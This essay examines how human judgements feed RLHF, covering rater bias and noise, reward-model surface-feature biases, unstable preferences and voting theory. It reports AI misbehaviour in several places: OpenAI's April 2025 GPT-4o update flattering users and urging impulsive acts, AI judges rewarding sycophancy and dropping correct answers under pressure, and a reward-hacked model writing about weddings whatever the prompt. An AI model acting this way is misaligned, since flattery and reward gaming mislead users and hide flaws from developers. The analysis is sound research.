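In 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 as a baseline. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he thought researchers should build the basic solution before working on its failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also rely on learning from expensive human judgements.

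He added that improving RLHF doesn't automatically count as progress on alignment, and that researchers should be able to say which important failure their work addresses. One of his examples is training systems to give correct answers when people can't easily judge them.

Critics object that RLHF covers up problems because it trains away behaviour that looks bad but can miss bad behaviour that looks fine. The polished system may then give its developers false confidence. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* adds that reinforcement learning can make a model more single-minded. It retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded too strongly for positive sentiment and ended up writing about wedding parties whatever the prompt.

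Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. He thought that without it, developers would hide the same problems with cruder fixes and would not be forced to find deeper solutions. He also suggested studying the problem directly by training a system on weak judges' verdicts and having stronger judges check the results. If the weak judges preferred the new answers but the stronger judges found just as many errors, the researchers would have found a case where RLHF had hidden a problem.

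## What happens when the judgements are biased?

Some of raters' mistakes cancel out when a developer collects more judgements. Suppose answer A, the plain explanation of mortgages, is better than answer B by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Raters who judge quality alone pick A 62% of the time. Noisy raters judge quality in the same way but click at random 40% of the time. Biased raters never click at random, but they give B an extra 0.8 for being longer. B then leads by 0.3, so they pick A 43% of the time.

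| Raters | One rater picks A | Majority of 100 picks A | Majority of 10,000 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge quality alone | 62% | 99% | Almost always |
| Noisy | 57% | 93% | Almost always |
| Biased | 43% | 7% | Almost never |

(A tied vote counts as half a win for A.)

A noisy rater and a biased one both pick the better answer, A, only about half the time. Adding votes makes a noisy group's majority more likely to be right, because random clicks pull A's share of the vote towards 50% but not below it. But it makes a biased group's majority more likely to be wrong, because the raters' preference for longer answers has already pushed A's share below 50%.

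A reward model trained on the biased votes would put B ahead by about 0.3. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about 0.4, so a careful developer might still suspect that A is better. With 10,000 votes, the margin of error is 0.04, and the developer would be confident in the wrong ranking. More data does harm because the developer is wrong about how it was produced, as with the colleagues who repeated the user's answer about the folder.

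This bias reverses the ranking only when the shorter answer leads by less than 0.8. If A were better by 2, the biased raters would still pick it 77% of the time. But training can extend the harm to more cases, because adding words is an easy way to raise the score on almost any prompt.

The votes don't show that the extra 0.8 is a mistake. If home buyers are better off with more detail, length is part of an answer's quality and B should win. Calling the 0.8 a bias requires a normative assumption, though most people would accept it if the extra words were padding.

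### Surface features in reward models

A reward model can have a bias that raters don't share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair by majority vote, and four reward models trained on the same public dataset scored it.

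People picked the longer answer 34% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60% of the time. People picked the answer with more jargon 21% of the time, and the models favoured it 48% of the time. The models favoured the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. They favoured lists almost 90% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so the models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Across all five features, the models contradicted the human majority 39% of the time.

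The reward models favoured sycophantic answers no more than people did. Three general-purpose AI models acting as judges picked them roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with these judges would therefore have rewarded flattery more.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to find out where the reward models' biases came from. When only one answer used a list, raters preferred it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A model that gives higher scores to jargon will predict such data slightly better than chance, even if the raters were rewarding something that often comes with jargon, such as expertise.

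The imbalance in the training data explains only part of the pattern. It was large for lists, where the models agreed with people, and small for jargon, where they didn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that training can magnify small patterns in the data. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A more direct test would be to train a reward model from scratch on balanced data and see whether the bias disappeared.

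To reduce the bias, they added training pairs that penalise each feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Disagreement between the models and people on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed.

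The benefit was clearest for vagueness and jargon, where disagreement with people fell by 23 and 17 points respectively. For length, the models picked the longer answer 15 points less often, but disagreement fell by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. A model can pick the longer answer as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs. If people pick the longer answer in 34 of 100 pairs and a model picks it in 45, they might disagree on as few as 11 pairs or as many as 79.

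For lists and sycophancy, disagreement rose slightly, though again within the margin of error. The models hadn't overvalued these features before the extra training, so it overcorrected them. No person had judged the new pairs. Their labels rested on the assumption that adding the feature to a worse answer never makes it the better one, which is reasonable for padding but less so for a list that makes an answer easier to read.

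### What raters believe about the system

A rater's choice can also depend on what she thinks the system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly has good reason to prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives worse than she expected, her choice may cause it to drive off the cliff.

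To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed people 15 pairs of driving videos. Both drives in each pair were legal, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. The analysis covered 46 people in each group.

People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we drew one person from each group, ignoring ties, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The instructions also said that the choices would help improve the car, which encouraged people to think about its abilities, so raters who only compare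 two finished answers may be less affected.

A rater with a false belief about the car may want exactly the right thing, unlike the raters who overvalue length, but her mistake can still make the system worse. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs, and varied both how often it moved at random and how often the simulated rater assumed it did. When the agent never moved at random, the average return was 7.9 with a rater who knew this and 3.5 with one who assumed it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the average return was −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with one who assumed it never did.

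Raters with accurate beliefs about the agent didn't always produce the best result. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, a rater who assumed it was perfect produced a return of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for a rater with accurate beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues still recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, or regularly showing them how it currently behaves.

### The GPT-4o update

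In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including a different use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the company thought the feedback had probably amplified the problem.

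OpenAI didn't publish how much weight it gave each signal, but a made-up example shows how the weights could matter. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal and loses by 1.5 points on users' ratings. If the ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25. If they make up 50%, it loses by 0.25, even though the ratings contain the same information.

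A defender of the strong form, the claim that adding human judgements never makes a system worse in expectation, could therefore blame the weighting, because the ratings would have done no harm at some weight, possibly zero. Good's theorem depends on this freedom to ignore evidence, but developers can use it only if they can tell when a weight is wrong.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, though none of its pre-release checks specifically tracked sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. User tests of this kind measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users' taste for agreement had distorted the training, it could have distorted these measures in the same direction.

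The episode is good evidence against the strong form as a claim about how companies train their systems in practice. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report how the same update performed without the ratings. Someone who blames the weighting can keep the claim only by adding the condition that the weighting is right, which OpenAI failed to meet despite all its tests.

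The weak form, that human judgement usually adds something, is easier to defend. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' judgements had given a warning that the automated tests and the users' judgements had not.

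The users' ratings also had some value because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If it measures this by asking users later, it will still be relying on declared preferences, but from people who have had time to see how the advice worked out.

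### When the bias is known

A developer who knows the size of a bias can subtract it. The biased votes on mortgages put B ahead by 0.3. Subtracting the 0.8 due to length puts A ahead by 0.5, which is correct. After this correction, the same 10,000 votes make the developer confident in the right ranking instead of the wrong one.

A known bias can make choices more informative. Suppose response A is better than response B by 3 points. Unbiased raters pick A 95% of the time, and with so few votes for B, it is hard to tell whether A leads by 2.5 or 3.5. After 100 votes, the standard error is about 0.5. If raters' bias toward length adds a known 3 points to B's score, they split evenly, and the standard error falls to 0.2. Similarly, a handicap match can reveal more about two players' strengths than a match one of them nearly always wins.

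In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that simulated people could also reveal more about their values by acting irrationally. In one test, an observer watches how a driver deals with two cars in the next lane and tries to work out which of four sets of values she has. Identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars whatever her values, so her driving provides almost none. A short-sighted driver who plans three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if she cares a lot about speed and merges otherwise, so her driving provides about 1 bit.

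Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational rater picks A over B every time, whether A is better by 0.1 or by 3, so her choices don't reveal the size of the gap. Raters who err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes pick A 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. Reward models trained in the usual way depend on such mistakes to learn how much better one answer is than another.

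Chan and colleagues tested many kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random environments. At some strength, every kind except one based on how people perceive gains and losses could be more informative than perfect rationality. This advantage depended on the observer knowing how the person was irrational. An observer who assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random noise could do worse than one who ignored the person's behaviour.

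Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough for the observer to do much better than it did by assuming noise. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another gave better results than assuming noise.

### How accurate must the model of people be?

Even the type of bias is harder to identify in real raters. In the test of surface features, people picked the longer answer only about a third of the time. A developer who had read that raters like long answers and subtracted points for length would have corrected these judgements in the wrong direction.

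Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much a slightly wrong model of people can distort the values that an observer infers from their actions. Their first theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing how hard to turn a wheel. It shows that, whatever actions the observer has seen, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose values are very different from those the observer infers.

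The proof constructs this person to fool the observer. In one example, the observer sees someone pick a single number between 0 and 1. The person behaves as the model predicts except in a tiny interval around that number. If their values lie at one extreme, they give numbers in that interval a billion times more weight than the model assumes. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

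Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that people respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. The theorem then limits the error in the inferred values:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average mismatch between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act. The constant c is larger when changes in the person's values have a stronger effect on the probabilities of their actions. Halving the mismatch halves the limit. The assumption is plausible but doesn't always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

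The mortgage example satisfies the assumption as long as the score gaps stay within a fixed range. Ignoring length makes the estimated gap wrong by 0.8. Correcting for half of the bias leaves an error of 0.4 and puts A ahead by 0.1, so the ranking is right even though the model of raters is still wrong. Correcting for only a quarter of it leaves B ahead by 0.1. A better model of raters therefore makes the scores more accurate but may not change which answer wins.

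Hong and colleagues also tested real behaviour, using recordings of ten people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from their flying. Its estimates became more accurate as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards how they really flew, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

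This is compatible with the finding that a bad model can be worse than none, because treating a very short-sighted driver as a good planner is a large error. The evidence supports improving a roughly correct model of how people err. It is less useful to a developer who doesn't know how people err, because both studies judged success against values the researchers already knew. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model of a person would identify that person's values, which leaves open where the model comes from.

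### Training raters to fit the model

A developer could train raters to fit the preference model instead of changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People compared pairs of short paths in a game where a vehicle gains points for collecting coins and reaching a destination, and loses a point for every move.

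Most RLHF methods for such tasks assume that people tend to prefer the path that earns more points within the clip. People may instead judge how good the decisions were. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the destination can earn more points in the clip and still be a poor choice. The researchers tried to encourage one way of judging or the other:

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging decisions |
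|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure for each path | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

In the last row, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the other asked which showed better decision-making. The researchers suspect that the lesson on judging decisions didn't carry over to a new game because the calculation tired people out. In a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, a question designed to encourage a third way of judging significantly shifted people towards judging decisions instead.

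The groups were small, but most interventions also improved the behaviour that a system learned from people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training helped in this way, but one of their results contradicts this. People taught to count points in the original game did so, yet a system that learned from their choices did worse than one that learned from an untrained group. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out each object's value from choices based on total points. Training can therefore make people's choices fit a model of preference better while making those choices less useful to learn from.

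The aim was to change how people express their values without changing the values. The researchers had told everyone in this game how many points each object was worth. Nobody can give a rater such a list for explanations of mortgages. If a company trains her to ignore length, her choices will fit a model that ignores length. They won't show whether she has stopped rewarding padding or stopped reporting that she finds detail useful.

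A company may train a rater to ignore the length of a response. Whether this matters depends on why her judgement counts. If her job is to apply the company's standards, the training only makes her instructions clearer. If she represents the public, the company has decided for her whether length should count, when she was supposed to help decide that.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliberately collect more than one kind of judgement. People who judge outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people who judge decisions will say that buying a ticket was a mistake. Both judgements are right, and a developer who trained every rater to judge the same way would learn only one of them.

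## What if people have no stable preference to declare?

A developer can correct a rater's bias towards long answers only if the rater has some underlying preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

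Answers four years apart generally differed no more than answers two years apart, which suggests that the differences didn't come mainly from people changing their minds. Converse concluded that the public consisted mostly of people with a fixed opinion and people who answered at random. If a share s of the public has a fixed opinion and the rest flip coins, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. This equals 65% when s is 30%, which leaves 70% with no opinion.

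The model fitted answers to one question almost perfectly. That question was about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds. Critics could also blame unstable answers on badly written questions. Converse replied that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same question.

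A less pessimistic explanation fits the typical figure equally well. Suppose the public is evenly divided, and everyone has a favoured side but picks it only 77% of the time. Then 65% would still take the same side in two interviews. In both populations, just under half would give the same answer three times in a row, so three interviews aren't enough to distinguish them. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than a lack of opinions.

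### Preferences that depend on the question

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. Students who chose the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the other one.

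Suppose a student is offered a safer bet with a 90% chance of $10 and a long shot with a 30% chance of $30, which both pay $9 on average. He chooses the safer bet, but says it is worth $8 to him and the long shot $12. He therefore prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $10 in cash, and $10 in cash to the safer bet. No ranking of the three fits all his answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that someone setting a price starts from the prize and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded more broadly that people often build a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent. An RLHF rater might therefore choose answer A over answer B but give B the higher score when she marks them separately.

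### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people in the United States scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings, and counted two scores from the same person as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

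| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

They then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to exactly the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted these cases by hand:

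| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 (57%) | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater is confused or inattentive | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
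| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A chatbot's agreement with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of inconsistency to study its effect on harm ratings. They compared how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts the same rater had scored. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. In simulated panels of five, leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on a reported 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the data too lenient as well as noisy.

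### Problems with the figures

Both headline rates include ratings that were probably sensible. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. Nearly all the others were different answers to the same prompt, and raters are supposed to score better answers higher. An appendix reports a much higher rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. That rate is almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, so it probably reflects differences between the answers more than instability in the raters.

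The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who agreed with that judgment and scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. A stricter count in the same paper includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and cases where someone scored the milder prompt as clearly worse. That count is 78 out of 673, or 11.6%. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

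The 44 repeats can't show how common unstable preferences are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. They matched the prompt and the answer but not the rest of the conversation. Someone who thanks a chatbot for its advice may score "You're welcome!" differently depending on whether the advice was good. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they had asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

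The link between consistency and strictness may partly reflect the scale, since a rater who scores everything near 100 can't produce a 15-point gap. The second measure partly corrects for this by comparing each rater with her own overall spread. But someone who gives 100 to every prompt about privacy and 0 to every prompt about finance would still look perfectly consistent. A rater who distinguishes between asking how a school records grades and asking for pupils' personal details would look less consistent because she paid more attention to the prompts.

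The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent ones did, but not how many prompts were tested. If the simulation used all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 would be 11%, and only the two counts combined would come close to 18.6%. The researchers also didn't test how many verdicts would change if they left out half the raters at random, which can also change the result of a close vote.

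### Asking the same people again

A better test is to repeat comparisons without first selecting the inconsistent ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this by having ten people repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with 74% agreement when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that many declared preferences are real but unsteady.

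People can be much steadier on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two responses were, and none of the repeated scores moved by more than one point. But judging similarity doesn't require raters to decide what they value.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. People did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised the rejected answer in detail.

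This doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary. The page hid the other answer, people may have trusted what it showed them, and some of their explanations still described the answer they had actually picked. Real annotation platforms also don't swap answers. The result is more worrying for methods that collect raters' reasons, because people can sincerely explain a choice they never made.

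Using AI judges didn't solve the problem. Most of the 15 models Wu tested nearly always detected a false statement about what they had chosen. But when Wu described their choice correctly and then pressed them to change it, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

### Is an unsteady preference still a preference?

Economists often use random-utility models, such as the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person's choices vary around an underlying preference. If a rater picks A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model treats this as a weak preference for A and scores A about 1.1 points higher on its log-odds scale. On this view, inconsistency is part of what the developer wants to measure.

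Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, where a rater weighs legitimate considerations differently on different days. They object that the model treats people the same way when they have no preference, or when their choices depend on something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the answers.

Raters without a preference do limited damage if they really choose at random. Like the noisy raters in the mortgage example, they shrink the lead of the answer other raters prefer but don't reverse it.

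Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model to test the effect of inconsistent ratings, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would improve one. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels swapped at random. Swapping about 16% of labels in a small model, or 33% in a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. (Swapping 16% of labels has the same average effect as replacing about a third of them with coin flips, because half of all coin flips are right.) When he swapped 10% of labels, the small model's accuracy in predicting choices fell by less than a point, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice the problem.

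With half the labels swapped, they contained no information, and picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. The reward model still gave its picks higher scores as the number of answers grew. Wu also reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, which changed the small model's preference on 40% of pairs. Reversing the clearest 30% changed it on only 23%. This could be a serious problem, because raters are least certain about close pairs. Reversing labels is more severe than real indecision, though, since someone who can't decide between two answers will still pick the better one about half the time.

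Choices that depend on something irrelevant are harder to deal with. Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B 95% of the time when A appears first and 55% of the time when it appears second. If the developer randomises the order, she picks A 75% of the time overall. If A always appears first, the reward model learns from the 95% figure and greatly overstates her preference.

Randomising works for order because nearly everyone agrees that order shouldn't count. Wording is harder. People respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", even though both describe the same fact. A developer can average over several wordings, but has to decide which of them ask the same question. That decision is a normative assumption the developer can't get from a rater's answers.

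### A precedent in environmental economics

Economists had a similar argument about contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a clean coastline. The method became very controversial after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when people's answers could affect how much a company owed in damages.

William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The implied value per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

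In *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued that answers to contingent valuation surveys don't measure preferences about the outcome being valued. People may be expressing general support for a good cause, or the pleasure of contributing to it. Diamond and Hausman thought policymakers would do better to rely on expert advice and public debate than on a doubtful figure, which they often use because they have nothing else.

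Michael Hanemann defended the method in the same year, replying that the bird study was a poor test. Its questionnaire had also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, and people could reasonably have treated all three as small. He added that most other studies had found people willing to pay more for larger benefits. In 1993, a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow had concluded that careful surveys could give courts a useful starting point. The panel recommended offering a "no answer" option and testing whether answers responded to the size of the benefit.

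RLHF raters usually have an easier task than respondents to these surveys did, such as choosing between two explanations of mortgages rather than putting a price on 20,000 birds. Even the bird study is some evidence that people want fewer birds to die, but it doesn't reliably measure how much they value preventing those deaths. A reward model also turns choices into numerical scores, and training relies on the size of the gaps between them. Diamond and Hausman's question therefore applies most clearly when raters judge unfamiliar or contested matters and have no way to say that they don't know.

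### One person wavering or two people disagreeing

Suppose 65% of the judgements a developer collects favour answer A, the plain explanation of mortgages, over answer B, the one with a table. Every rater could be picking A 65% of the time, or 65% of raters could always pick A while the other 35% always pick B. If each rater judges the pair once, the data look the same in both cases, and two different raters agree about 55% of the time.

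Asking each rater again would show whether their preferences are fixed. Raters with fixed preferences would make the same choice every time, while raters who waver would repeat their earlier choice about 55% of the time. If preferences are fixed, the developer could give each group of users the explanation it likes, but raters who waver don't form such groups.

A small number of repeats can therefore be good value. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, and calculate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But repeats wouldn't reveal, for example, that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because each can be consistent while answering a different question. The developer then needs to write clearer instructions or ask raters what they thought the word meant.

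Reward models seem to do worse where people can reasonably disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many people in ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, and 0.57 when it had several. The researchers then used an AI model to simulate ten votes on each training pair, so that the reward model could learn which choices were contested. This raised the correlation to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and barely changed it for the others. The estimates were three people's guesses about public opinion, so a real poll might give different results.

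### What a single score loses

Even if every rater has a stable preference and reports it honestly, a reward model can fail to represent what they want. Suppose there is a third explanation of mortgages, C, built around a worked example, and three equally large groups rank the answers as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

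Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two-thirds, but together they form a cycle.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. To reproduce all three majorities, A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible because it would put A about 2.08 above itself. The best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, which is half overall if raters judge every pair equally often. Equal scores then predict the correct number of wins, so the fitted model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair.

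A reward model trained on votes decided by coin flips would give the same scores. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the formula cannot represent a cycle. The developer could still see the difference in the votes themselves, which split 67–33 instead of 50–50.

Cycles also make the result depend on the voting method. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three established methods each pick a different winner. One of them, the Borda count, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20, although C has the fewest first places. A Bradley–Terry model trained on every voter's choice between every pair would produce the same order, because its scores would then rank the options by total wins. A developer who uses such a model has in effect chosen the Borda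 count, probably without meaning to.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any method for turning every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking must break at least one of two modest conditions, unless one person dictates the result. The first condition is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The second is that the group's ranking of A and B may depend only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to relax the second condition and let opinions about C affect the choice between A and B.

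Unlike an election for a single office, a chatbot can produce more than one outcome. Conitzer and colleagues point out that it can give different answers on different occasions or present several in one reply. It could also offer the home buyer all three kinds of explanation and let her choose.

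## Can raters or the model itself game the signal?

A rater with a clear, steady preference may still have a reason to misreport it. Suppose five users each rate from 0 to 100 how formally an assistant should address strangers, and the developer sets the formality to the mean. Their true preferences are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, so honest answers give a mean of 52. If the user at 60 answers 100 instead, the mean rises to 60, the level she prefers.

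She couldn't do this if the developer used the median, which is the middle answer. The median is 50, and it would stay there whatever number above 50 she gave. A number below 50 would lower it, but she wants it higher. Conitzer and colleagues give a similar example and note that misreporting never helps under the median if each person cares only about how close the result is to her own preference.

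Exaggeration also destroys information. If the developer takes the mean and all five users exaggerate as far as it helps them, they answer 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100. The mean is 50, close to the honest 52, but the developer sees a public split between extremes even though three of the five want something between 40 and 60.

A user can still manipulate the median by creating fake accounts. If the user at 60 opens two more accounts and answers 60 from each, the median of the seven answers is 60.

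### Why no voting rule is always safe

The median works here because anyone whose ideal is 60 prefers 50 to 40. People's rankings of chatbot answers don't have to follow a scale like this. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that honesty can't always be the best policy under a voting rule that meets these conditions:

- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
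- The rule picks a single winner from the rankings, without using chance.
- No single voter's favourite always wins.

Under any such rule, there is some situation in which a voter gets a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

The theorem can apply to RLHF even though a rater usually compares only two answers. Nobody has a reason to lie in an ordinary majority vote between two options, but a reward model combines the comparisons into scores for many answers, which can amount to a Borda count.

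In the earlier example with 23 voters, C beat B in the Borda count by 25 points to 24. Nine of the voters rank B first, C second and A last. If one of them claims to prefer A to C, C loses a point and ties with B. If two of them do, their favourite, B, wins by 24 to 23, even though they lied only about A and C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same incentive in RLHF and concludes that collecting feedback is partly an incentive-design problem.

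Raters can exploit such a rule only if they know roughly how it works and how others will answer, and paid annotators seldom do. Conitzer and colleagues accept that this ignorance may reduce raters' incentive to lie, but they compare relying on it to relying on secrecy for computer security.

### The cost of removing the incentive

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who answer comparisons to steer the finished system. Each rater values an answer by its features, such as length or formality, and gives each feature a personal weight. The developer wants the system that all the raters, on average, value most.

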